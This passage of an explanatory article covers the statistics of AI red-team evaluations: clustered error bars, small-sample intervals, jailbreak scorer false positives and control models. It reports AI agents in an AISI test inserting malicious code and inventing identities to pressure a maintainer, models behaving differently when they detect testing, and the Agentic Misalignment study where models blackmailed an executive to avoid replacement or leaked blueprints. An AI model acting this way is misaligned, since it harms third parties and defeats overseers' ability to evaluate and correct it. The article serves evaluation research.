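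Suppose *r* is 0.5 in the dispute. Many variants would then almost never work, and some would work nearly every time. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 200 runs give about as much information as 36 independent runs. The standard error rises from 3.2 to 7.6 points, and the lower bound falls from 24.7% to 17.5%, which is below the limit.

The accusation therefore depends on *r*, which few testers report. With these 200 runs, the lower bound stays above 20% only if *r* is below about 0.28. The data also don't show that the rate is within the limit. That would require an upper bound below 20%, and the one-sided upper bound is 42.5%.

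### How large the correction is in practice

Miller, who works at Anthropic, calculated both kinds of standard error for the company's models on three benchmarks. Two of them have several questions about each passage of text, and the third, MGSM, has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. The last column comes from squaring his ratios.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary error | Clustered error | Ratio | Equivalent independent questions |
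|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,000 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 700 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

Accounting for clustering more than triples the standard error on DROP but barely changes it on RACE-H, so no single adjustment would suit every test. For MGSM, the ratio of clustered to unclustered standard error implies a correlation of about 0.28 between scores on versions of the same problem. Miller also checked the error bars in Meta's Llama 3 report. He concludes that those on the reading-comprehension tests are probably too narrow because they ignore clustering, while some others are too wide because Meta used the formula for 0-or-1 scores on tests that give partial credit.

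Miller's paper shows how to calculate the correction but does not check it against the spread of repeated evaluations. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) makes that check with GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems in which each template produces many versions. Qiu had a small model answer the problems, then repeatedly drew sets of 100 and recorded how much the score varied. The standard deviation was 2.7 points when the 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten versions each. The correlation within a template was about 0.74. Ordinary 95% intervals stayed about the same width, but the share that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

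Correlations can also be small. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of software-repair tasks, Qiu found that the correlation between tasks from the same code repository was typically below 0.04. The 0.5 in the dispute lies within the range he found across his two benchmarks, and a tester has no good reason to assume a value without measuring it.

Qiu also found that clustered methods work badly with few clusters. He tested the cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole clusters at random, with replacement, and records how much the average changes. Its 95% intervals contained the true score 93% of the time with 20 templates and 85% with ten. When all the SWE-bench tasks came from one repository, the intervals never contained the true score, because every draw returned the same repository. Miller's formula has the same weakness, because with a single cluster the pairs cancel nearly all the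 ordinary variance and leave a standard error near zero.

Qiu suggests estimating *r* from other data, such as earlier systems' results on the same tasks, and multiplying the ordinary standard error by the square root of the design effect. In his tests, this raised the share of intervals containing the true score to between 93% and 98% for one-shot rates. For any-of-16 rates, the share was only 85% with 20 templates and 76% with ten, so testers can't rely on this correction for claims about any-of-*K* rates. Qiu also cautions that *r* is specific to a model and benchmark, so a value borrowed from another model is useful only for planning.

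### More seeds or more variants

A tester whose lower bound is just under the limit will naturally think of running more seeds. In the dispute, that would be almost useless. As the number of seeds per variant grows, the design effect grows nearly as fast, and the standard error approaches

√(0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5/20) = 0.072

If the measured rate stays at 30% and the correlation at 0.5, the lower bound approaches 18.1% as the tester runs more seeds on the same 20 variants. Extra seeds alone therefore cannot raise it above 20%, because the remaining uncertainty comes from which 20 variants the tester picked.

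More variants do help. The table shows several designs, assuming a correlation of 0.5. Its last column gives the power, which is the chance that the test would put the lower bound above 20% if the true rate were 30%.

| Variants × seeds | Runs | Lower bound if 30% succeed | Power |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 × 10 | 200 | 17.5% | 37% |
| 20 × 100 | 2,000 | 18.0% | 39% |
| 72 × 10 | 720 | 23.4% | 80% |
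| 98 × 2 | 196 | 23.4% | 80% |
| 200 × 1 | 200 | 24.7% | 93% |

The tester's design was likely to miss the effect even if the accusation was true. With ten seeds per variant, it would have needed 72 variants to reach the conventional 80% power. A tester who can easily write new variants should use one or two seeds for each, which gives at least 80% power with about the same 200 runs. If each new variant takes days to build, adding seeds may still be worthwhile, but with diminishing returns. Qiu calculates that going from five versions per template to ten reduces the standard deviation by only about 2% when the correlation is 0.74.

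The new variants must also differ from one another. Twenty variants made by changing the names in two original tasks are closer to two clusters than to twenty. Qiu found a version of this problem in his own first analysis, which split the templates into two groups that were meant to be separate. Most of the original questions behind one group's templates also appeared in the other, because GSM-Symbolic uses the same questions at several levels of difficulty.

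Lowering the temperature so that repeated runs agree doesn't help either. Miller gives the example of true/false questions on which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0 the model always gives its likelier answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. This removes the variance within questions but triples the variance between them. It can also change the average, so that the tester is measuring a different rate.

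These figures assume that the 20 variants are a sample from a much larger family. Qiu's full formula multiplies the variance between variants by the share of the family that the tester left out. If the rule covers only these 20 variants, that share is zero and only the seeds contribute uncertainty, so the standard error drops to 2.3 points and the lower bound rises to 26.2%. If the family has 40 variants, the bound is 20.8%.

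The tester can therefore show that this prompt exceeds the limit on average over these 20 variants, but not over a large family of similar tasks. Which result is needed depends on what "a banned task" means in the rule. If the tester decides that it means only these 20 variants after seeing the wide error bar, that decision is another forking path, because it was made in response to the results.

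### Why the usual formula fails in small samples

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent scores roughly follows a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that the approximation is reasonable for benchmarks with thousands of questions but unreliable below a few hundred.

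The method estimates the uncertainty of the measured rate from the rate itself. If a model fails all ten attempts, the measured rate is 0, so the standard error is 0 and the interval has no width, which wrongly implies that the model can never succeed. If it succeeds nine times out of ten, the upper end of the interval is 109%. Less extreme results have a subtler problem, which is that the interval contains the true rate less often than it should. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with known true rates, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 independent questions, and less often with fewer.

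They compare several alternatives:

- The Wilson interval keeps every true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured one, using the standard error that the true rate would imply. It cannot shrink to nothing or go outside 0% to 100%.
- The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact probabilities. It leaves out a rate only if that rate would give a result at least as high, or at least as low, as the observed one less than 2.5% of the time. It contains the truth at least 95% of the time whatever the true rate is, so it is usually wider than necessary.
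- The Bayesian interval starts by treating all rates as equally likely. After *c* successes in *n* runs, the updated probabilities follow a standard curve called Beta(1 + *c*, 1 + *n* − *c*), and the interval is its middle 95%.

The table applies all four methods to ten attempts.

| Successes | Usual formula | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Bayesian |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 28% | 0% to 31% | 0% to 28% |
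| 3 of 10 | 2% to 58% | 11% to 60% | 7% to 65% | 11% to 61% |
| 6 of 10 | 30% to 90% | 31% to 83% | 26% to 88% | 31% to 83% |
| 9 of 10 | 71% to 109% | 60% to 98% | 55% to 100% | 59% to 98% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval because both came close to the stated 95% coverage in their simulations without the extra width of Clopper–Pearson. That is good advice for comparing models on a benchmark, but an accusation may justify using Clopper–Pearson. The simulations averaged over many true rates, and a method can be right on average while falling short at some of them. The accused developer's system has one true rate, and the developer would want Clopper–Pearson's guarantee of at least 95% coverage whatever that rate is.

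The problem is harder to fix when runs are also clustered. In the simulations, Miller's clustered intervals contained the true value too rarely in small samples. Only a Bayesian model that gave each cluster its own success rate produced intervals that contained the true value as often as stated at every sample size. This model had an advantage because the team generated the data from the same kind of model, with the same starting assumptions. When the team generated the data differently, the Bayesian intervals still generally did no worse than the usual ones.

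The dispute has only 20 clusters, so the lower bound of 17.5% needs a check. Replacing 1.645 with the larger multiplier for 20 observations lowers the bound to about 17%. Wilson's method with an effective sample size of 36 raises it to 19.2%, but this figure is rough because an effective sample size is not a real count of runs. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, warns against putting one into the Clopper–Pearson formula for the same reason. She recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each cluster has its own rate, as in Bowyer and colleagues' simulation. All three figures are below 20%, but the highest is close enough that the developer should not claim to have won the dispute easily.

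### Three in ten against six in ten

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can attack a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

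The April result of 3 successes in 10 attempts is strong evidence that the system can do the task, but it gives only a rough estimate of how often the system succeeds. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%.

Chance could easily explain why the observed success rate doubled in a month. If the two versions were equally good, the nine successes would be spread at random over the 20 attempts, and a split at least as uneven as 3 and 6 would occur about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The difference therefore isn't significant. It would take more than 40 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 30% and 60%.

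This does not show that the versions are equally good. A Bayesian calculation that starts with all rates equally likely gives about a 90% probability that the newer version has the higher success rate. The newer version also completed a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier one had never done. AISI is probably right that the newer version is stronger, but the comparison of 3 and 6 successes is only modest evidence for that.

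Suppose a rule set the limit at a 20% success rate on The Last Ones. The one-sided Clopper–Pearson lower bound is about 9% for the earlier version (3 in 10) and 30% for the newer one (6 in 10), so only the newer version would be over the limit. A regulator could report both results correctly and still be wrong to conclude that the two versions differ.

When two models attempt the same set of varied tasks, subtracting their scores task by task gives a more precise comparison, because easy and hard tasks affect both models. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, reports that leading models' scores on individual questions correlate at 0.3 to 0.7. Task-by-task subtraction doesn't help on The Last Ones, which is a single task.

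For the same reason, the intervals above describe only further attempts on this one network. Even a thousand attempts would not show how often Mythos Preview could break into other companies' networks. For its separate suite of shorter cyber tasks, AISI calculates error bands by hierarchical resampling. It draws tasks at random with replacement, draws runs within each chosen task, and recalculates the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time. It repeats this 1,000 times, so the bands reflect variation between tasks as well as between runs. The bands for the strongest models extend very far upwards because those models succeeded in nearly every attempt at the suite's longest tasks. Separately, the estimates are uncertain because only six tasks take experts eight hours or more.

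In the charts of progress through The Last Ones, the shaded area spans the worst run to the best. Readers could easily mistake it for an error bar. That range tends to widen as a tester adds runs, while an error bar on the average narrows.

### What counts as one trial

A tester has to choose a trial unit before using any of these formulas. Anthropic advises clustering on the unit of randomisation, which is whatever the tester sampled independently. If the tester drew passages and then asked five questions about each, the unit is the passage. In the dispute, it is the task variant. Some dependence is less obvious. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* points out that results also vary with hardware and the test environment. Runs that share a faulty server may fail together even if their tasks are unrelated.

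AISI had to deal with unexpected dependence in July 2026. It ran a cyber test 122 times with seven models, with open internet access and the developers' cyber misuse filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

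The 19 actions occurred in 10 of the 122 runs, or 8.2%, with a Wilson interval of about 5% to 14%. Dividing actions by runs gives 15.6%, which overstates the share of runs that went wrong because some runs contained more than one action. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%), and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. The 8.2% therefore depends on the mix of models that AISI tested.

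AISI found that the 19 cases "clustered into a few connected behaviours", mostly from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. The runs were not independent either. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate and instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used what it had left. Suppose a rule limited such behaviour to 10% of runs. A calculation that treats the runs as independent would put the lower bound for Mythos 5 at about 13%, above the limit. If several of the nine runs went wrong because of what one agent had left behind, that bound is too high. Runs that could not access what other runs left behind would provide better evidence. The incident does prove that Mythos 5 can behave this way, but AISI says that it cannot yet say how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

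The model card for Anthropic's Claude 2 shows how a published figure can leave the unit unclear. According to Kaur, the card reports that for four of 328 held-out prompts, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. If the prompt is the unit, the rate is 1.2%, with a Clopper–Pearson interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not state how many of them were harmful.

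The rate per response is usually more relevant than the rate per prompt because users receive responses, but readers can't calculate it from the card. If a prompt counted as a case when any of its five responses was harmful, the published 1.2% is an any-of-5 rate, and between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, or 0.2% to 1.2% of the total. The system could therefore exceed a 1% limit on prompts but not the same limit on responses. According to the card, about half of the responses in one of the four cases were affected, so responses to the same prompt tended to resemble one another. If the card had given the number of harmful responses to each prompt, readers could have calculated both rates and the clustered standard error.

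Kaur argues that when a tester adapts each prompt to the last answer, the whole campaign is one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred messages. For a second independent trial, somebody has to start again with a different operator or seed and nothing carried over. The tester in the dispute carried out a single search, writing 50 prompts and finding one that seemed to work. The 200 confirming runs provide evidence about that prompt's success rate, but the search provides only one observation of how often an ordinary user would find such a prompt.

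## Measuring how often the procedure raises a false alarm

The tester calculated the 30% figure and its error bars by assuming that all 60 flagged runs were real successes. In most large tests, a program or a model flags the runs, and it makes mistakes. The same prompts, scorer and statistics could raise an alarm for a model that is within the limit, so readers need to know how often that happens.

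### Why a long search finds the scorer's mistakes

Suppose a scorer wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of 500 harmless outputs is

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 0.99

A tester who keeps searching for an output that the scorer flags will almost always find one, even if the model cannot do the task. So even an existence claim requires someone to verify the output itself.

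Any-of-*K* rates have the same weakness. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a scorer with this error rate, given 50 harmless answers to each request, would count 39.5% of the requests as successful.

Some search methods raise more false alarms because they use a scorer during the search. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of model-based scorers, examines two such methods. Best-of-N sends up to 10,000 slightly garbled copies of a request and keeps the answer that a scorer rates most harmful. GCG-REINFORCE, a variant of the GCG jailbreak, uses the scorer's ratings to adjust the prompt. Either method can select whatever fools the scorer. Human raters did not find the flagged outputs more harmful as the searches went on, though this is partly because most of those outputs were non-refusals from the start. Nguyen's team advises using a separate scorer for the final count, which helps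 as long as the two scorers don't make the same mistakes.

### Measured rates and true rates

Two numbers describe a scorer's accuracy. The true positive rate (TPR), or sensitivity, is the share of dangerous outputs that it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless outputs that it flags. If *t* is the true rate of dangerous outputs, Chouldechova and colleagues show that on average

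measured rate = TPR × *t* + FPR × (1 − *t*)

Take a scorer that flags 90% of dangerous outputs and 15% of harmless ones. A model with a true rate of 10% would have a measured rate of 0.09 + 0.135, or 22.5%, and would appear to break the 20% limit in the dispute. A tester who knows both error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

*t* = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The scorer's error rates have to be right for the particular model under test. Chouldechova's team describes two models that each have a true rate of 50%, and a scorer that is 80% accurate on both. The measured rates are 46% and 60%. The scorer must therefore flag 76% of dangerous outputs and 16% of harmless ones from the first model, but 90% and 30% from the second. The second model looks more dangerous only because the scorer flags its outputs more readily.

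False positives matter most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a model produces a dangerous output once in 10,000 runs, and the scorer flags 90% of dangerous outputs and 1% of harmless ones. A million runs would give, on average:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dangerous | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 flagged outputs (under 1%) are dangerous, and the measured rate of dangerous outputs is about 100 times the true rate. For even half of the flags to be correct, the scorer could wrongly flag no more than about one in 11,000 harmless outputs. The correction formula is little help here because it is very sensitive to small errors in the assumed false positive rate. If the tester assumed 0.99% when it was really 1%, the corrected estimate would be about twice the true rate of dangerous outputs.

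### How often scorers are wrong

In one test, Nguyen's team translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, then translated the answers back into English. The keyword scorer, which counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, gave the attacks a success rate of 96.0%. A trained classifier gave 62.7%, and a language model following a written rubric gave 2.7%. When the team read 50 of the answers from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English. Nobody had checked the language-model scorer against human labels, so 2.7% may also be wrong, but the keyword figure is clearly much too high.

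More careful scorers still make mistakes. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six widely used scorers on two sets of answers that people had labelled. The best was JADES, which splits each harmful request into sub-questions and scores the answer to each. It wrongly flagged 5.8% of the failed attacks in one set and 3.9% in the other as successes. Even at the lower rate, it would have a 98% chance of flagging at least one of 100 independent failures.

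Overall accuracy can hide this problem. The scorer JailbreakBench was 85.5% accurate on Mu's second set, which has 330 answers, 73 of them real successes. A scorer that never flagged anything would have been 78% accurate. Mu's percentages imply that JailbreakBench flagged 85 answers, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 real successes. These mistakes partly cancelled out, leaving its total of 85 fairly close to the true 73, so a tester who compared only the totals would have overrated the scorer.

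*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports much worse results. It compared four model-based scorers with 6,642 human labels. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, the scorers did only slightly better than chance. The team labelled only outputs that another scorer had already flagged, which left out most of the easy refusals, so the result doesn't show that the scorers are close to chance on ordinary answers. It is more relevant to prompt search, because flagged outputs are what a searcher reports. In the paper's highlighted example, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks compared, but the lowest after the team corrected for false positives.

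The gap between two scorers' results also varies from model to model. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, ran two popular scorers on about 5.27 million outputs. The success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% for particular models. Differences this large can change which model appears more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an experiment in which a rule-based scorer put an attack's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT scorer put it at 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet.

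Using several scorers is a weaker safeguard than it seems. *AdversaBench* (2026) warns that high agreement between scorers can mean very little when they flag nearly everything. If two scorers each flagged 95% of outputs at random, they would agree about 90% of the time by chance, but Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, would be zero. In the *Coin Flip* audit, the scorers were nearly unanimous on several types of request and still disagreed with the human labels.

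Sometimes people cannot settle the answer either. For *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two raters labelled 240 answers, and 108 remained ambiguous or only partly harmful even after the raters resolved their disagreements. On the 132 clear cases, OpenAI's GPT-4o matched the human label 103 times (about 78%) and Meta's Llama Guard 102 times (about 77%). The team chose many answers on which scorers disagreed, so error rates are probably lower on ordinary answers.

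A scorer can return a false positive even when the output has no content. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), GPT-4o marked replies consisting only of punctuation as correct up to 35% of the time. It was checking answers to questions with known solutions, but a scorer that judges danger can fail in a similar way. According to Chouldechova's team, the scorer that Huang's group used for Generation Exploitation flagged outputs containing only the marker for an unknown word or for the end of the text. Huang's group noticed these outputs and filtered them out.

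### Checking the flagged outputs

A tester can verify an attack on software by running it on an isolated copy of the target. An expert should check instructions for a weapon by reading them, and nobody should test them by following them. How strict the check should be depends on the claim. *A Coin Flip for Safety* labelled outputs by whether the model was trying to comply, and counted an answer as harmful even if its instructions would fail. That standard suits a claim that safeguards failed, but a capability claim needs evidence that the instructions work.

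Reviewers can verify an existence claim by checking one successful output, however long the search that found it. For a rate claim, checking only the outputs that the scorer flagged as successes is not enough, because removing false positives can only lower the rate. Reviewers should also read a random sample of the unflagged outputs to estimate how many successes the scorer missed. They should see flagged and unflagged outputs mixed together, without knowing which model produced them or how the scorer judged them.

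Beyer and colleagues recommend checking about 100 outputs by hand whenever someone tests a new attack or defence. This is a reasonable minimum for a rate claim, but it is too few to show that a scorer is reliable enough for a long search. A scorer that makes no mistakes on 100 harmless outputs could still have a false positive rate of about 3%, which would mean wrongly flagging about 300 of every 10,000 harmless outputs.

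Testers can also choose a scorer that makes fewer false positives but misses more successful attacks. Under the StrongREJECT rubric, which Nguyen's team used, the scorer should instead "err on the side of giving higher scores". That may be sensible for a developer looking for weak points, who can discard the false leads later. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) proposes replacing a single open-ended judgement with several simpler tasks to reduce false positives, even though the scorer will miss some successful attacks. The paper tests this scorer only on smaller models.

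In the invented dispute, independent experts review the tester's 60 flagged outputs and reject 6 because the system did not complete the banned task. The strict scoring rule considered earlier would have rejected 12. The review leaves 54 successes in 200 runs, or 27%. If the runs were independent, the one-sided 95% lower bound would be 21.8%, still above the 20% limit. But the claim now fails if the correlation between runs of the same variant is above about 0.09, whereas before the review it failed only above 0.28.

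The tester could fairly ask the experts to review the 140 unflagged runs as well. If they found six successes the scorer had missed, the rate would return to 30%.

### Comparing the result with control models

A full test also includes the choice of prompts, the stopping rule and the testers' judgement calls, and these can cause a false alarm even when the scorer makes no mistakes. The most direct way to measure all these errors together is to run the whole procedure on two control models, one known to be above the threshold (a positive control) and one known to be below it (a negative control).

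Kaur writes *q*₁ for the chance that a procedure produces the dangerous output from a model above the limit, and *q*₀ for the same chance with a model below it. An alarm is *q*₁/*q*₀ times as likely if the model is above the limit as if it is below, and this number is called the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the odds of a crossing before the test by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after an alarm.

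Suppose one procedure raises an alarm 90% of the time when a model is above the limit and 10% of the time when it is below. An alarm is then nine times as likely for a model above the limit as for one below it. If a second procedure's rates are 90% and 85%, an alarm is only 1.06 times as likely. For a regulator who put the chance of a crossing at 10% before the test, an alarm from the first procedure would raise that chance to 50%, and an alarm from the second would raise it to 10.5%. Both procedures detect models above the limit equally often, so the regulator couldn't tell from their detection rates alone which one to trust.

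A failed search is also evidence, with a likelihood ratio of (1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀). The table gives the reciprocal, which measures how strongly a failure favours the developer. The first two rows use Kaur's rates, which are illustrative, not measured. The third uses the tester's confirming design, which has a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 37% chance of detecting a true rate of 30%.

| *q*₁ | *q*₀ | An alarm favours a crossing by | No alarm favours compliance by |
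|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 9 times | 9 times |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 1.06 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.37 | 0.05 | 7.4 times | 1.5 times |

If a test seldom raises false alarms, an alarm from it can be fairly strong evidence that a model crossed the threshold, even if the test often misses real crossings. An alarm is almost no evidence when the test raises one for nearly every model.

### Choosing the controls

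Developers can make a positive control by training a copy of the model without refusals or by fine-tuning it on the dangerous task. To check whether testers can uncover a hidden ability, a developer can train a copy to do the task only when the prompt contains a password, then have the testers try to get it to do the task without the password. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build positive controls but almost never report how often their procedures succeed on them.

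Negative controls are harder to find. An older model, or a copy trained without the relevant material, may be unable to do the task at all, which makes it a safe choice but often too easy a test. The dispute's search would hardly ever raise a false alarm on a control whose prompts all had true rates of 10%, but it usually would if they were all exactly at the 20% limit. The control should be close to the limit, because a developer accused on narrow evidence may well have a model that is too.

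When a rule covers any prompt that an ordinary user could write, nobody can try them all, so nobody can be certain that a control is below the limit. Testers have to rely on extensive measurements of the control, and they should agree with the developer on which control to use before the test. The control's outputs should also resemble those of the model being tested, since a scorer may make different mistakes on a different style of writing.

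Measuring *q*₀ precisely takes many repetitions. To show with 95% confidence that a search raises a false alarm less than 10% of the time, testers would need 29 complete searches of the negative control without an alarm. At 1,000 runs each, that is 29,000 runs. This may be practical for an automated search, but few teams could do it if each search takes an expert a week. Testers who cannot measure *q*₀ well can use an upper bound for it, which gives a cautious estimate of how much evidence an alarm provides.

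### When a model recognises the test

A model above the limit may behave well because it detects that it is being tested. The *q*₁ measured on a positive control will then be too high for the model under test, and a failed search will be weaker evidence of compliance than it appears. For the procedure with rates of 0.9 and 0.1, suppose the model detects half of all searches and avoids the dangerous output whenever it does. Its true *q*₁ is 0.45, so a failed search favours compliance by a factor of about 1.6 instead of 9.

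More prompts may not solve this. If the model detects at the start that it is being tested and behaves well throughout, hundreds of prompts can all fail for that one reason. If there is a 50% chance of this, a search of any length would fail at least half the time on a model above the limit, so a failed search could be at most twice as likely with a compliant model as with one above the limit. Kaur makes a more general version of this argument, but admits that she has not proved how much information an adaptive search could obtain.

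An alarm loses less of its value as evidence. With *q*₁ at 0.45, an alarm is still 4.5 times as likely if the system has crossed the threshold as if it has not. A model that detects the test could also cause a misleading alarm by treating an artificial scenario as fiction and playing along, so testers should make the control runs exactly as realistic as the real ones.

### What a failed search shows

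If a tester makes *n* independent trials and sees no dangerous outputs, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is the rate *p* at which this would happen 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

For small rates the upper bound is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kaur gives an exact upper bound of 0.57% for a test with no dangerous outputs on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. That result would be good evidence against a rate of 1%, but a model with a rate of 0.1% would produce the same result 59% of the time.

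The bound also depends on the scorer and on how varied the prompts are. If the scorer catches only 90% of dangerous outputs, the bound rises to about 0.64%. If the 520 requests came from about 20 templates, with about 25 versions of each and a correlation of 0.1 between versions, the design effect would raise the bound to roughly 2%.

Even a correct bound covers only requests like the ones in the test. Kaur compared 9,089 real user queries with the prompts in AdvBench and another benchmark. The benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the users' queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

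The number of trials needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Kaur's example, a regulator starts with even odds that a model is safe and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The test results must then be at least 100 times as likely if the model is safe as if it is unsafe. Distinguishing a dangerous-output rate of 1% from 0.5% would take 915 trials with no dangerous outputs, and distinguishing 0.1% from 0.05% would take 9,204. Three failed searches by a procedure with a detection rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 would also be enough, because they give a ratio of 9 × 9 × 9, or 729.

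A few dangerous outputs can also favour the developer. A model that produces dangerous outputs at a rate of 1% would produce about five in 520 trials, and a model with a rate of 0.5% would produce two or three. Exactly one dangerous output is nearly seven times as likely at the lower rate. That output, if verified, would still prove that the model can produce a dangerous output.

An adaptive search counts as one trial however many messages it contains. After one failed search, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 95% on the chance that another such search would succeed. Ten independent failures would lower that bound to 26%. A positive control can make a single failure more informative. If the same kind of search succeeds on nine in ten models known to be above the limit and one in ten below it, a failure is nine times as likely for a model below the limit as for one above it.

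### Repeating the search on a control

In the dispute, an independent team repeats the tester's original search five times on a control model just below the 20% limit. Each time, a different person writes 50 new prompts and runs each one 20 times. In four of the five searches, the best prompt succeeds at least 8 times out of 20, the result that first made the tester suspicious.

The estimated false-alarm rate is therefore 80%. Even if the search always raised an alarm for models above the limit, an alarm would be only 1.25 times as likely for those models as for the others. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on five repetitions, and its 95% Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 28% to over 99%. Even at 28%, an alarm would be at most 3.5 times as likely for models above the limit, so the tester's 40% is weak evidence of a crossing at either rate.

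This does not undermine the confirming run, which tested a fixed prompt on new task variants. To check that run in the same way, the team would have to follow each of the five searches with its own confirming run. Even if none of those runs had a lower bound above 20%, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 45%, so five repetitions would do little to confirm the design's intended 5% rate.

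After the experts' review, the confirming run may not raise an alarm. With 54 successes and a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same variant, the lower bound is 14.9%. The developer can't treat the lack of an alarm as proof of compliance, because a run of this design would fail to raise one 63% of the time even if the true rate were 30%.

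## Deciding whether the search was elicitation or fishing

Retesting a winning prompt on new tasks can show that its success was not luck, but a developer who accepts the new success rate may still call the search unfair. If the tester kept rewriting the situation until the model misbehaved, the result may reflect the tester's persistence more than the model. The best-documented argument of this kind concerns an experiment in which AI models blackmailed a fictional executive.

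### The blackmail study

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 models from several developers. Each model played Alex, an AI agent that read a fictional company's email and could send messages without human approval. Its instructions gave it the goal of serving American interests. The emails revealed that the company was abandoning this goal, that an executive named Kyle would replace Alex later that day with a model that shared the company's new aims, and that Kyle was having an affair.

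The team didn't tell the models to blackmail Kyle, but it closed off the alternatives. The emails implied that colleagues had failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the rest of the board couldn't be reached, and that Kyle's likely successors agreed with him. The team ran the scenario 100 times on each model and used Claude Sonnet 3.7 and text-matching rules to classify the transcripts. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each attempted blackmail in 96% of runs.

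The team also ran a version with the threat of replacement but no conflicting goal. In a separate espionage scenario, a supposed competitor asked for confidential blueprints, and the model had a conflicting goal but faced no threat. The table gives the results for six of the models.

| Model | Blackmail: goal conflict and threat | Blackmail: threat only | Espionage: goal conflict only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
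| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% | 76% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

When the team removed both the threat and the conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and only one espionage run, by Llama 4 Maverick, ended in a leak. Adding a direct instruction not to use people's personal affairs as leverage cut Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

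Anthropic disclosed that it developed the scenarios by repeatedly revising the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. Aengus Lynch, who worked on the study, wrote when it came out that he had been "iterating hundreds of prompts to trigger blackmail in Claude". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the remark in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*.

In April 2026 David Sacks, co-chair of the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, called the study irresponsible. He told Fox Business (*Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*) that the researchers had to revise the prompt over 200 times to get a headline. He said blackmail was "really the only logical result" in their scenario, and the model was following instructions, not scheming. He added that, a year later, nobody had seen such behaviour outside a test.

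### Whether 200 prompts could produce the result by chance

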